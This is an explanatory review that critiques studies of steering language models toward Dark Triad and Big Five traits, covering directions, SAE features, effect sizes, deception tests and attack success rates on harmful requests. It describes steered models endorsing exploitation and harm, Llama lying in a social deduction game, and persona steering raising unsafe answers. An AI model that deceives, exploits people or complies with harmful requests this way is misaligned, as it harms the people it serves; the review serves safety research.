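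Steering tests confirm that the answer-word directions are less effective than the statement direction. Blas and colleagues compared six kinds of direction on the Big Five: four from probes trained on "Yes" and "No", one difference in means from the same answers, and one difference in means from the statements. In open-ended text, the statement direction had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, and the answer-word difference in means did in 1.2%. The gap was much smaller on a Big Five questionnaire, with 47.3% for the statement direction and 28.6% for the answer-word difference.

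Their results for conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, show how a questionnaire can hide the problem. The scores below are the most extreme that steering with each direction produced, on a scale of 1 to 5. Without steering, the model scored about 4.0 on the questionnaire and 3.7 on the open-ended questions.

| Source of the direction | Questionnaire, steered up | Questionnaire, steered down | Open-ended, steered up | Open-ended, steered down |
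|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "No" | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Statements | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The two directions look almost equally good on the questionnaire, but in the open-ended answers, one of them has much less effect on how the model describes what it would do. An increase in a steered model's SD3 score could be misleading in the same way.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Each layer has its own direction, and steering can use any strength, so researchers have to search for a good combination of layer and strength. Blas and colleagues measure strength in units of half the difference between the two averages, which makes strengths comparable across layers. At each layer, they increased the strength, α, in whole steps and added the direction at every token of the reply. Adding it at only every second, third or fourth token had less effect.

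After each increase, the model took the questionnaire and answered open-ended questions about everyday situations. The answers began with "I would" and ran to at most 64 tokens. A classifier trained on judgments of grammatical acceptability scored their fluency. The search stopped when any of the following happened:

- average fluency fell below 95% of its level without steering
- more than 5% of the answers fell below 90% of that level
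- the model repeated all its answers word for word for three steps

The researchers chose the layer and strength that had the strongest effect on the trait while keeping the output fluent. The best layers for open-ended answers were usually near the middle of the model.

The trait scores in this search came from a text classifier trained on the same statements that had produced the direction. It was therefore biased toward answers that resembled those statements, and it scored each answer without the question. Blas and colleagues acknowledge this bias and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was also given the question, for their final comparison with prompting. But they had already used the classifier's scores to choose the layers and strengths.

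The best strengths can be large. For conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, α was 9 in both directions. In the toy model from the first section, one unit is (1.5, 2) and the midpoint between the two averages is (3.5, 0). Adding nine units to an activation at the midpoint moves it to (17, 18), nine times as far from the midpoint as the callous average. Steering this strongly exaggerates the difference between the two sets of text and may produce an activation unlike any the model computes when it reads an ordinary callous statement.

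### Results for the Big Five, and one essay about a fish

The search worked in 13 of the 14 models, but it produced only one valid result in the smallest Gemma model. In 11 models, steering brought out the Big Five traits in open-ended answers more strongly than an established prompting method did, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the prompt with the direction worked better than either alone in 13 models.

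Low agreeableness is the closest of these traits to the Dark Triad. When Blas and colleagues steered away from agreeableness, the text classifier's agreeableness scores fell to between 1.0 and 2.0 in all 13 models. Steering with a simple averaged direction can make a model sound very disagreeable. But a disagreeable answer may be only blunt or competitive, so this doesn't establish that the model became exploitative.

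Steering one trait also moved others. To measure this leakage, Blas and colleagues correlated the target trait's score with each other trait's score as α increased, then averaged the absolute values. The average was 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B. They describe it as how far the other traits move per unit of steering, but a correlation does not measure the size of a change. If the target's score rises from 3 to 5 while another trait's score rises in proportion from 3.0 to 3.1, their correlation is 1 even though the second trait has barely changed.

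The same distinction matters for the dark core. To find out whether a psychopathy direction also makes a model Machiavellian, a researcher would need the size of both changes:

spillover = (change in Machiavellianism) / (change in psychopathy)

A value near 1 would suggest that the direction represents something the traits share, while a value near 0 would suggest a more specific effect. Blas and colleagues report neither the changes nor the correlations for the Dark Tetrad.

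The most detailed dark example is a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct essay about the film *Finding Nemo*. While it wrote, the model was steered first toward conformity to feminine norms, then toward sadism, and finally toward conformity to masculine norms. In the sadism passage, Nemo's worried father Marlin becomes a master of manipulation who delights in his captives' suffering. The prompt asked only for a short essay about the film, so the cruelty came from the steering.

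But the cruelty belongs to a character in the essay, and the model doesn't threaten or deceive the user. A judge scoring text for signs of sadism could rate both a cruel story and cruel treatment of a person highly, although only the second is harmful conduct. The essay is grammatical but gets the film badly wrong, so a fluency limit doesn't ensure that steered text stays accurate. Blas and colleagues also report fluent dark answers to open-ended questions, but they don't score these answers. The essay and similar free-form examples needed some manual adjustment of α.

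### Fifty behaviors in one model

Bas and Novak (2025) report scores that cover the dark traits in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a study of 50 behaviors. They revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *What Can We Actually Steer?* The first version grouped Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with deception, manipulation, sycophancy and hallucination in a "misalignment" category. The other categories were personality traits, public figures, formatting styles, and recognizable types of people such as pirates and vegans.

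Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts meant to elicit it and five meant to elicit opposite or neutral behavior, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. If the contrasting prompts for psychopathy were neutral, the direction could include a general tendency to play a role, because only the psychopathic prompts would have given the model a character to play.

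GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance. As a comparison, Bas and Novak told Llama in a prompt to be the kind of person they wanted. The averages for trait expression were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

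Bas and Novak conclude that steering is good at changing a model's dispositions and poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. They also say misalignment behaviors are among the most steerable, but steering beat prompting by an average of only 1.9 points in that category. Hallucination alone gained more than 60 points. If that gain was also relative to prompting Llama, the category would have to contain more than 30 behaviors for steering to match prompting on the rest, on average. They name only eight, so most of the advantage probably came from a few behaviors, and we can't assume that the dark traits shared it.

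Bas and Novak discuss only one of the three dark traits individually, psychopathy, and they present it as an exception. Steering Llama with the averaged direction produced less psychopathic text than prompting it to play a psychopath. This doesn't mean that steering made Llama less psychopathic than it normally is.

The reason is unclear. Layer 15 may have been a poor choice for this trait, or the contrasting prompts may not have captured it well. There is also some doubt about the baseline, because the chart of these comparisons names Llama-2-70B while the method description names Llama 3.1 8B. If the chart is right, the decline could partly reflect the difference between the two models.

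### Why expression rises and then falls

Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined for most behaviors, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Low strengths make the model's text more characteristic of the trait, but higher ones eventually make it repetitive or disconnected, and a judge then finds less of the trait in it.

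Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. The steered answers often displayed the steered behavior instead of addressing the user's question. If these averages include the highest steering strengths, a carefully tuned direction would do better. Even so, a high trait score in this study may come from a response of little use to anyone, including someone trying to cause harm.

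Blas and colleagues found that trait expression increased almost in a straight line with steering strength, which seems to contradict the rise and fall. In 89% of their 130 cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the steered trait. But they stopped the search when fluency declined and fitted each line only from zero to the strength with the highest score, so the lines end at about the point where a fall could begin.

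The two studies also measured text quality differently. A well-formed sentence that has nothing to do with the question can pass a grammar classifier but would get a lower score for relevance from GPT-4.1. So Blas and colleagues' finding that steering had little effect on fluency is compatible with the large losses in the other study.

The amount of text behind a direction affects how hard researchers can push. Bas and Novak found that directions built from more examples tolerated stronger steering, which they illustrate with the vegan persona. The raw difference between the two averages became smaller as they added examples, yet steering improved. A simple calculation explains how both can happen. Suppose each side has n independent examples and the activations on each side have a total variance of S, summed over all their entries. If v is the true difference, the expected squared length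 of the measured one is:

|v|² + 2S/n

The second term is noise. In the toy model |v|² is 25, and we can let S be 125. With 10 examples on each side, the expected squared length is 50, and half of that is noise. With 100 examples it is 27.5, and with the 500 that Blas and colleagues used it is 25.5. As the number of examples grows, the measured direction gets shorter and more accurate, and steering with it adds less random disturbance to the activations. Examples that share a prompt are not independent, so asking 20 questions per prompt helps less than the formula implies.

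A large separation between the two sets therefore does not guarantee a good direction. Across the 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found a correlation of only −.045 between separation and the average trait score under steering. Fifty behaviors are too few to rule out a weak positive or negative correlation, but separation did not usefully predict which directions would work.

Average scores also hide failures on individual prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs for every behavior tested. On some inputs, steering produced the opposite of the intended behavior. A psychopathy direction could therefore raise the average score while making some answers more considerate.

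### An early study of personality and safety scores

In *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to connect steering, dark traits and safety. They steered two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, along directions for qualities other than the Dark Triad traits. They then recorded how the models' scores changed on TRAIT, the scenario test that covers the Big Five and the Dark Triad.

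Some of the directions represented a person's background, such as poverty or political ideology, and came from SAE features. The others represented what Yang and colleagues call short-term pressures, such as assertiveness and trust. To find these directions, they compared activations under two contrasting prompts and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most.

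The contrast between two pressure prompts can easily capture the wrong quality. For achievement striving, one prompt described a person who constantly chases success at the expense of relationships, and the other a person who strives for success while keeping relationships in balance. Both people are ambitious, so the comparison removes much of the ambition and leaves the difference in their social lives. In most of the other pairs, one person is happy and admired while the other is isolated or frustrated, so directions built from those pairs may all point partly toward cheerfulness.

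Under background steering, TRAIT scores changed by up to 7.1 points in the larger model and 52.5 points in the smaller one. Under pressure steering, they changed by up to 27.7 points in the larger model and 53.5 in the smaller. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more stable personalities, but the smaller model may have been steered more strongly. They steered the two models at different layers and strengths, without a common unit like the one Blas and colleagues later introduced.

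Background steering also lowered the larger model's scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions in seven categories. The largest drop, 6.8 points, was on questions about offensive content when the model was steered toward poverty. SafetyBench tests whether a model can recognize a problem, such as an offensive remark, so a lower score does not show that the model would write offensive text or help with a crime.

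Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger background features make the model overconfident or weaken its safety training. General damage to the model's reasoning could produce the same decline. Steering with random directions of equal length would help distinguish between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

An example in the paper shows how unstable the answers could be. When asked whether a reply was polite, the larger model answered "no" at strengths from 100 to 400, "yes" at 600 and 800, and "no" again from 1,000 upward. The researchers chose a strength of 800 for the larger model's SAE features because the model's preferences among the answer letters had stabilized there. At 400 or 1,000, the same question would have counted differently toward the safety score.

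Answer letters can bias a result in another way. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that some models are easier to steer toward answers in a particular position. If the darker option appears more often in that position, steering could raise a dark-trait score without changing the model's character. Researchers can check for this by repeating each question with the options in a different order, as Li and colleagues did when they gave the SD3 to unmodified models.

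## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features: exploitation and the claim about deception

In May 2026, Berg and Lulla reported a Dark Triad experiment that used SAE features instead of an averaged direction. They raised three features at a time in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested exploitation and deception separately. They concluded that steering made the model much more exploitative but no more deceptive. If they are right, a model could pass every test for deception and still exploit people.

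### Choosing features by contrast and by label

For the contrast method, Berg and Lulla compared Llama's responses to 140 items from four questionnaires under a dark and a prosocial persona. The dark prompt described a Machiavellian person who is "willing to exploit and deceive without remorse", and the prosocial prompt described someone who values honesty, cooperation and empathy. The three features most active in the dark responses relative to the prosocial ones were:

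- "Manipulation and control" (feature 10428)
- "Disregard for societal expectations" (feature 55602)
- "Acting without consequences" (feature 57234)

The label search queried the feature database for "Machiavellian", "narcissistic" and "threats", and selected the features labeled "Threats" (197), "Narcissistic" (49639) and "Machiavellian concepts" (22052). It did not include "psychopathic" or "callous", so the comparison covers only one choice of search words and may not apply to label search in general.

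To check whether the contrast method was stable, they repeated it with 15 handwritten scenarios, each with a dark and a prosocial reply. The manipulation feature again came first, but the other two features they steered dropped out of the top five. The only other feature in the top five both times was "Whatever it takes", which they did not steer. The check therefore supports the choice of the manipulation feature but not of the other two steered features.

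A feature's label can be a poor guide to how it steers a model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how closely features in two of Google's Gemma-2 models match the text on which they are active, and how strongly they affect the output. For the second measurement, they gave the model a neutral opening, raised one feature strongly, and checked whether the words associated with that feature became more likely. Few features scored high on both. One feature was active on the word "primary", but raising it strongly only made the model repeat "school". Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with little effect on output.

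The contrast method doesn't fully avoid this problem, because it also selects features by when they are active, without testing how they affect the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the few features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results across several steering methods and tasks. One concept can be split among several features, so a short list can omit some that would steer just as well. Both of Berg and Lulla's persona prompts mentioned honesty or deception, but none of the top three features' labels did. Features that affect lying may have been further down the list.

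### Six conditions and five tests

Berg and Lulla tested the contrast features at weights of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4, and the label-searched features at 0.4. They compared these with the unsteered model and with an unsteered model whose prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. They ran each condition five times.

The tests were the SD3, the Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy, the 12 scenarios, the 20 moral dilemmas and the six sender-receiver games. Of the 12 scenarios, three concern exploitation, three callousness, two aggression, two grandiosity and two deception. In the dilemmas, a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counts as endorsing harm.

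| Condition | 12 scenarios (1–5) | SD3 (1–5) | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features, 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast features, 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features, −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label-searched features, 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

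At 0.4, the contrast features raised all three SD3 traits, with psychopathy rising most (1.35 points), followed by Machiavellianism (0.56) and narcissism (0.36). On the empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 and affective dissonance from 1.25 to 2.33, with higher scores on both being darker. Cognitive empathy fell from 3.92 to 3.50.

Four of the 12 scenarios accounted for 7.0 of the about 9.2 points gained across all scenarios in that test. The model became more willing to report a colleague's error for personal advantage (from 2.00 to 4.00), claim credit for a team's work (2.00 to 4.00), let a beneficial misunderstanding stand (2.00 to 3.60) and retaliate for a public insult (2.00 to 3.40).

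Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the weight by trying several combinations on the SD3 and the 12 scenarios, which also supply their main results. This slightly favors the contrast features, because the setting was chosen for doing well on those tests. They report no such search for the features found by searching labels, which may need a different weight.

The chosen setting is also close to the point where steering makes the model's answers unusable. When the researchers raised five features instead of three at 0.4, the model gave usable answers to only 3 of the 12 scenarios.

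### What the effect size of 10.62 measures

Berg and Lulla describe the change in the 12 scenarios as an effect of d = 10.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₀ is the average before steering, m₁ is the average after it, and s combines the standard deviations of the two conditions, 0.05 and 0.09:

s = √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) ≈ 0.073

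d ≈ (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.5

The gap between 10.5 and 10.62 comes from rounding. In a study of people, s would be the spread between different people, and a d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. In this experiment, s is the spread between five reruns of the same model on the same questions. If one answer changes by one point, the average of 12 answers changes by 0.083, so a standard deviation of 0.05 means about one answer varied between runs.

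The value of d therefore depends heavily on how much randomness the researchers allowed. If they had removed all randomness, s would have been zero and d infinite, even though steering would have changed the answers no more than it did. The Machiavellian prompt's d is so large (106.89) for the same reason.

Other results in the study show how little these values resemble human effect sizes. The label-searched features lowered the average in the 12 scenarios by 0.05, which gives d = −1.55. Berg and Lulla sensibly treat this as no measurable change, but it would be a very large effect in a study of people. Calculated the same way, the fall in cognitive empathy has a d of about −10, yet they describe it as intact in their abstract.

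The raw change is easier to interpret. An increase of 0.77 is about a fifth of the distance from 1 to 5, while the Machiavellian prompt produced an increase of 3.45. On the SD3, the steered model's psychopathy score rose by 1.35, which is roughly two standard deviations among people (the standard deviation was 0.63 in the human studies that Li and colleagues pooled). No comparable human data exist for the 12 scenarios, which Berg and Lulla wrote themselves.

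The variation between scenarios also matters for predicting what the model would do in a new one. Some scenarios gained two points and others gained none. The standard deviation of these gains is at least 0.75, so the average gain is at most about one standard deviation. Rerunning the same 12 questions would not reduce this uncertainty, but adding scenarios would.

### What each feature did

Berg and Lulla also raised each contrast feature by itself at a weight of 0.4.

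| Features raised | 12 scenarios | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | 30% | 36% |
| Disregard for societal expectations | 1.72 | 20% | 30% |
| Acting without consequences | 1.70 | 36% | 50% |
| All three | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |

The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness. It also made the model endorse exploiting a child and smothering a baby to avoid capture.

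The "acting without consequences" feature had the broadest effects. Steering with it alone raised incongruent harm as much as steering with all three features together. It was the only feature that individually increased retaliation for an insult, hiding a sexually transmitted infection from a partner, and ignoring bullying.

Berg and Lulla say that "Disregard for societal expectations" had the narrowest profile, making the model more strongly endorse harms it already accepted without adding new ones. The table doesn't fit this description well. Incongruent harm rose from 20% to 30%, or five more endorsements in 50 answers, and this feature produced the largest individual increase in the 12 scenarios.

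The features are probably not interchangeable, although that alone doesn't rule out a common dark core. Berg and Lulla go further and say that the features work in synergy, because their combined effect in the 12 scenarios is greater than the sum of their individual effects. The sum is actually larger:

0.19 + 0.34 + 0.32 = 0.85 > 0.77

The average score therefore shows no synergy, though there may be some in particular scenarios. Two scenarios, letting a misunderstanding stand and retaliating for an insult, stayed near their unsteered scores when the researchers raised any one feature, but together gained 3.0 points when they raised all three. The other ten scenarios showed the opposite of synergy, gaining about 6 points with all three features raised, while the gains from raising each feature separately add up to roughly 10.

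Even in those two scenarios, the combination of features may matter less than how far steering moves the activation. If the three feature directions have equal lengths and are at right angles, raising all of them by 0.4 moves the activation √3 times as far as raising one by 0.4, or as far as raising a single feature by about 0.69. Raising a single feature by 0.4 might leave the model's answer at 2, while raising the same feature by 0.69 moves it to 3. Berg and Lulla would need to test single features at the higher weight to separate the effect of combining features from the effect of a larger change.

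### Label-searched features and moral dilemmas

Berg and Lulla conclude that the method of finding features determines whether they change behavior as well as self-report. In their view, features found by contrast change both, while features found by label change only self-report. The results on the SD3 and the 12 scenarios fit this conclusion, since the features found by label raised the SD3 score by 0.40 but had almost no effect on the scenarios.

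In the moral dilemmas, the label-searched features raised harm endorsement about as much as the contrast features did, from 20% to 46% in congruent dilemmas and from 20% to 56% in incongruent ones. Berg and Lulla say the methods differed consistently across the three tests where they compared both, which they list as the SD3, the empathy questionnaire and the 12 scenarios. They leave out the dilemmas, although their main table gives results for both methods there too.

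In the 12 scenarios, as in the moral dilemmas, the model picks a number for a hypothetical choice. If the scenarios count as behavior, the dilemmas probably should too, though one could argue that a dilemma measures stated opinion instead.

The 56% figure also conflicts with another of the paper's findings. The dilemmas form ten pairs, each with a congruent and an incongruent version. The paper reports that five pairs, including torturing a suspect for information and testing drugs with lethal side effects, were immune to steering, with scores of 1 or 2 in every condition. The model could therefore endorse harm in at most five of the ten incongruent dilemmas, or 50%. Over five runs of ten dilemmas, 56% means 28 endorsements, so at least three must have come from the supposedly immune group.

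In two of the other five pairs, the unsteered model already endorsed harm. The remaining three changed under the contrast features, and Berg and Lulla suggest they did so because the harmful option benefits the person choosing it. This explanation fits hiding an infection from a partner, but it fits less well with the incongruent versions of the other two, which involve exploiting a child to feed a family and smothering a baby to avoid death.

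### Steering the opposite way, and random features

If the features control harmful tendencies, lowering them should make the model less harmful. Steering at −0.4 lowered Machiavellianism from 3.00 to 2.64 and psychopathy from 1.65 to 1.43, as expected. But harm endorsement doubled to 40% in congruent dilemmas and rose to 36% in incongruent ones. Callousness also rose, from 1.77 to 2.10.

Narcissism rose to 3.47 when Berg and Lulla lowered the features. They don't state the unsteered score, but the other two traits and the overall average imply that it was about 3.03. That is an increase of about 0.44, compared with 0.36 when they raised the features. They acknowledge that these features don't give clean control in both directions. Because narcissism rose in both cases, it is also doubtful that the increase under dark steering reflects anything specific to narcissism.

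A general disturbance of the model could explain some of these results. In the dilemmas, the model rejected most harmful acts before steering, so almost any loss of consistency would increase the number it endorsed. A disturbed model might also give more answers near the middle of a scale. Several scores moved toward the middle at 0.4, including psychopathy (from 1.65 to 3.00), affective dissonance (1.25 to 2.33) and prosocial empathy (5.00 to 4.00).

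Berg and Lulla report no random-feature control that would test this explanation. *REINS* (2026), a study of refusal, includes one that sets the same number of randomly chosen SAE features to zero. An equivalent control for Berg and Lulla would raise three random features at 0.4 and repeat every test.

A general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain all of these results, because callousness went past the midpoint to 3.73 and two of the 12 scenarios reached 4.00. The label-searched features are also a partial control, because they disturbed the model enough to change its SD3 and dilemma scores but not its scores in the 12 scenarios. The increase in exploitation is therefore better supported than the increase in harm endorsement, which also occurred with the label-searched features and with steering in the opposite direction.

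### The sender-receiver game

The claim that deception did not change depends partly on the sender-receiver games. In such a game, option A might pay the model 5 and the receiver 6, while option B pays the model 6 and the receiver 5. The model can truthfully tell the receiver that A is better for them, or tell a profitable lie by saying that B is better.

Llama gave identical answers in every condition of the lying test, and Berg and Lulla take this as confirmation that the features don't affect strategic lying. But one of those conditions was the Machiavellian prompt, which told the model to manipulate others for personal gain and moved scores on the 12 scenarios almost to their maximum. Answers on a useful test of lying should change under such a prompt. Because they didn't, the lack of change under steering is only weak evidence for Berg and Lulla's conclusion.

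Berg and Lulla's checks suggest why the answers never changed. When they reversed the order of the two messages, the model switched from answering 2 to answering 1, so it was following the message's content and not its position. But when they swapped the payoffs between A and B, the model still recommended B. In the example above, that swap would make B better for the receiver, and the same message would be true.

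Presenting each game twice, with the option labels swapped, separates three kinds of sender. A truthful model never lies, a strategic liar lies both times, and a model that always recommends B lies once. Llama behaved like the third kind, because its number of lies depended on which option the researchers had called B, not on whether lying would benefit it.

When Berg and Lulla let the model explain its choice, it wrote that one outcome was better for itself even in games where both options gave it the same payoff. The instructions may have added to the confusion, because the system prompt for every test described a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, but the game accepts only 1 or 2.

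### The two deception scenarios

The 12 scenarios provide better evidence. Two of them test deception. In one, the model could let a colleague take the blame, and in the other, it could hide a car's defect from a buyer. The model scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, on both before steering and in every steered condition.

Unlike the games, these items can detect a change. The Machiavellian prompt produced an average of 4.83 over 12 items, or 58 points out of 60, so neither deception item could have scored below 3. The prompt therefore raised both items by at least two points, while steering raised neither.

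This is evidence that the features had less effect on these choices than on others, but it comes from only two items. Their starting scores also complicate the comparison. The four scenarios with the largest gains all started at 2.00. The unsteered average of 1.38 across all twelve scenarios implies a total of about 16.6 points, which leaves about 8.6 for the other eight. The minimum score is 1, so nearly all of those eight must have started there.

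Those eight scenarios together gained only about 2.2 points under steering. Even if all of that came from the six that don't involve deception, their average gain was under 0.4. Much of the apparent difference between exploitation and deception may therefore be a difference between choices the model rejected slightly less firmly and those it rejected completely. Steering can still raise the lowest score, though, since "Acting without consequences" raised the score for ignoring bullying from 1.00 to 2.00.

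Recording only the chosen digit can also hide a change. Suppose steering raised the model's probability of answering 2 instead of 1 on a deception item from almost zero to 20%, so that the odds in favor of 1 were 4 to 1. Berg and Lulla sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds to 16 to 1. The chance that five runs would all produce a 1 is:

(16/17)⁵ ≈ 0.74

The researchers would miss a change of that size about three times out of four. They could detect it by recording the probabilities of all five digits. More scenarios about lying, with unsteered scores near 2, would also make the comparison with exploitation fairer.

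### Which choices count as deception

The steered model did change its answers to some questions that involve misleading people. It became more willing to leave a beneficial misunderstanding uncorrected, which Berg and Lulla classify as exploitation, and to claim credit for a team's work, which they classify as grandiosity. In the moral dilemmas, it switched from rejecting to endorsing the choice to hide an infection from a partner.

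Other researchers would count at least some of these as deception. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model admits a specific mistake to a user affected by it. They specified what the model had to disclose, so leaving it out counted as dishonest. By that standard, hiding the infection is plainly deceptive, and letting a misunderstanding stand would be too if the model knows the truth and has a duty to correct it.

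Limiting deception to false statements doesn't make the original claim fit the results neatly either. Concealing a car's defect and concealing an infection are both omissions, but steering changed only the answer about the infection. Steering also doubled the score for claiming credit for other people's work, which can require a false statement.

Steering increased several kinds of self-serving choice, including some that depend on another person's false belief, but left two particular deceptive choices unchanged. These results don't show that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms in the model.

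### Safety training as an explanation

Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may explain the result. Developers have made truthfulness a major goal of training, so Llama may be more resistant to pressure to lie than to pressure to exploit people or be callous. Berg and Lulla say that future work should test this explanation.

The low starting scores for deception fit the idea, but the other scenarios that started near 1 fit it equally well. If training had protected honesty in particular, we would expect deception items to resist steering more than equally unacceptable acts of callousness or aggression. Berg and Lulla don't report scores for enough individual scenarios for us to make that comparison.

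Llama also lies fairly readily under other conditions. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models the role of a hidden leader in a social game, at the point when other players demand to know the leader's allegiance. Lying might win the game for the leader, who would probably lose by telling the truth. Every model lied at least once, but each was tested only 2 to 30 times, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

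In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, Llama-3.3-70B led the slugs and claimed to be a snail. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to stop the lies by steering SAE features whose labels mentioned deception. The model kept lying whether they turned the features up or turned them down as far as possible. Turning down features related to bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. These results support Berg and Lulla's distrust of labels, but also show that honesty training doesn't prevent Llama from lying when a game rewards it.

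Herbster and colleagues showed that steering can change Llama's honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except for a final instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. They trained a classifier to separate the activations from the honest and dishonest answers, and used the result as a steering direction.

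An accompanying post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, reports how this direction affected Llama on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict facts they know. Steering raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The post also reports steering models that played impostors in the game *Among Us*, who need to lie to win. Steering reduced the impostors' share of wins from 51% to as little as 5%.

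These experiments make the model more honest, so they don't establish that steering could make it lie when it normally tells the truth. Training might make it harder to steer the model toward lying than toward honesty, or the reverse. But the experiments do show that changing Llama's activations can affect whether it lies. A simpler explanation for Berg and Lulla's result is that their three features have little to do with honesty.

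A researcher could check this by measuring the cosine similarity between the honesty direction and each of the three features at the same layer. If the similarity is near zero, steering with the features may not affect whatever controls lying. Steering against the honesty direction in Berg and Lulla's deception scenarios would then test the training explanation. If the scores stayed at 1, that would strengthen the case for a special resistance to lying.

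### Steering compared with fine-tuning

The steering result seems to conflict with the earlier fine-tuning study, in which Lulla and colleagues found more deceptive lies on average in the same type of sender-receiver game. The fine-tuning data could explain the difference, because some examples contained outright rejections of honesty, whereas none of the labels for the three steered features mentions lying.

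The conflict may also come from the game. Lulla and colleagues give no separate deception score for Llama. If Llama also recommended option B regardless of the payoffs in that study, any training that disrupted this pattern could change how often it lied without making it more strategic. A fair comparison would give the original, steered and fine-tuned versions of Llama the same games, play each game again with the payoffs swapped between the two options, and count how often each version lies in both arrangements.

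## Whether dark-trait steering raises compliance with harmful requests

A steered model that endorses taking credit for a colleague's work might still refuse to write malware, and Berg and Lulla did not test for this. Researchers usually measure compliance with harmful requests by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests that get an unsafe answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, come closest to testing whether steering models toward Dark Triad traits raises their compliance with harmful requests. They gave models 25 personalities, four of them dark, and compared the effect of describing a personality in the prompt with that of steering toward it. Despite the similar name, results about the "Dark models" of Chia and colleagues (2026) don't bear on Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, because those models' traits are harmful ways of answering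 people in crisis.

### Dark personas built from Big Five directions

The 25 personas include ten with a single Big Five trait set high or low, ten that combine several traits, four dark ones and a neutral one. Li, Yang and colleagues tested them on four standard models with about 380 harmful requests in eight domains, including cybersecurity, violence, fraud and emotional manipulation. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Its labels matched the majority vote of three automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 itself, on 90.5% of a sample of 1,500 answers.

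To steer, they first found a direction for each Big Five trait from 200 pairs of matched sentences and scaled it to length 1. They then added the directions that make up a persona:

h' = h + α(d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + …)

Each d is +1 for a trait's high pole and −1 for its low pole, and traits at a moderate level are left out. The steering used α = 1 at eight layers of each standard model.

The paper built a direction for each Dark Triad trait, rather than extracting one, by taking the trait's Big Five profile from a 2008 study of human personality and summing the matching Big Five directions.

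| Persona | Big Five profile |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | low conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness, low neuroticism |
| Narcissism | the same |
| Psychopathy | high openness, low conscientiousness, low agreeableness, low neuroticism |
| Dark Triad composite | high openness, low conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness, low neuroticism |

Li, Yang and colleagues deliberately gave Machiavellianism and narcissism the same profile, to see whether the two labels make a difference in a prompt. Steering therefore adds the same vector for both traits, and both have an attack success rate of 59.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, so the steering results can't distinguish them. The profile is also odd for Machiavellianism, because it describes a careless and disorganized person, who would be a poor strategic manipulator.

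The psychopathy result is also doubtful because its steered ASR equals that of another persona, the "calm manipulator", to three decimal places on all four models. The paper lists different profiles for the two personas, and four exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They may have received the same steering vector by mistake, in which case at least one of the listed profiles is wrong.

### Prompting and steering compared

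The dark columns below average the four dark personas. The columns for all personas include the dark ones but not the neutral one.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Dark, prompted | All, prompted | Dark, steered | All, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 29% | 17% | 63% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11% | 49% | 32% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 36% | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4% | 45% | 29% | 4% | 4% |

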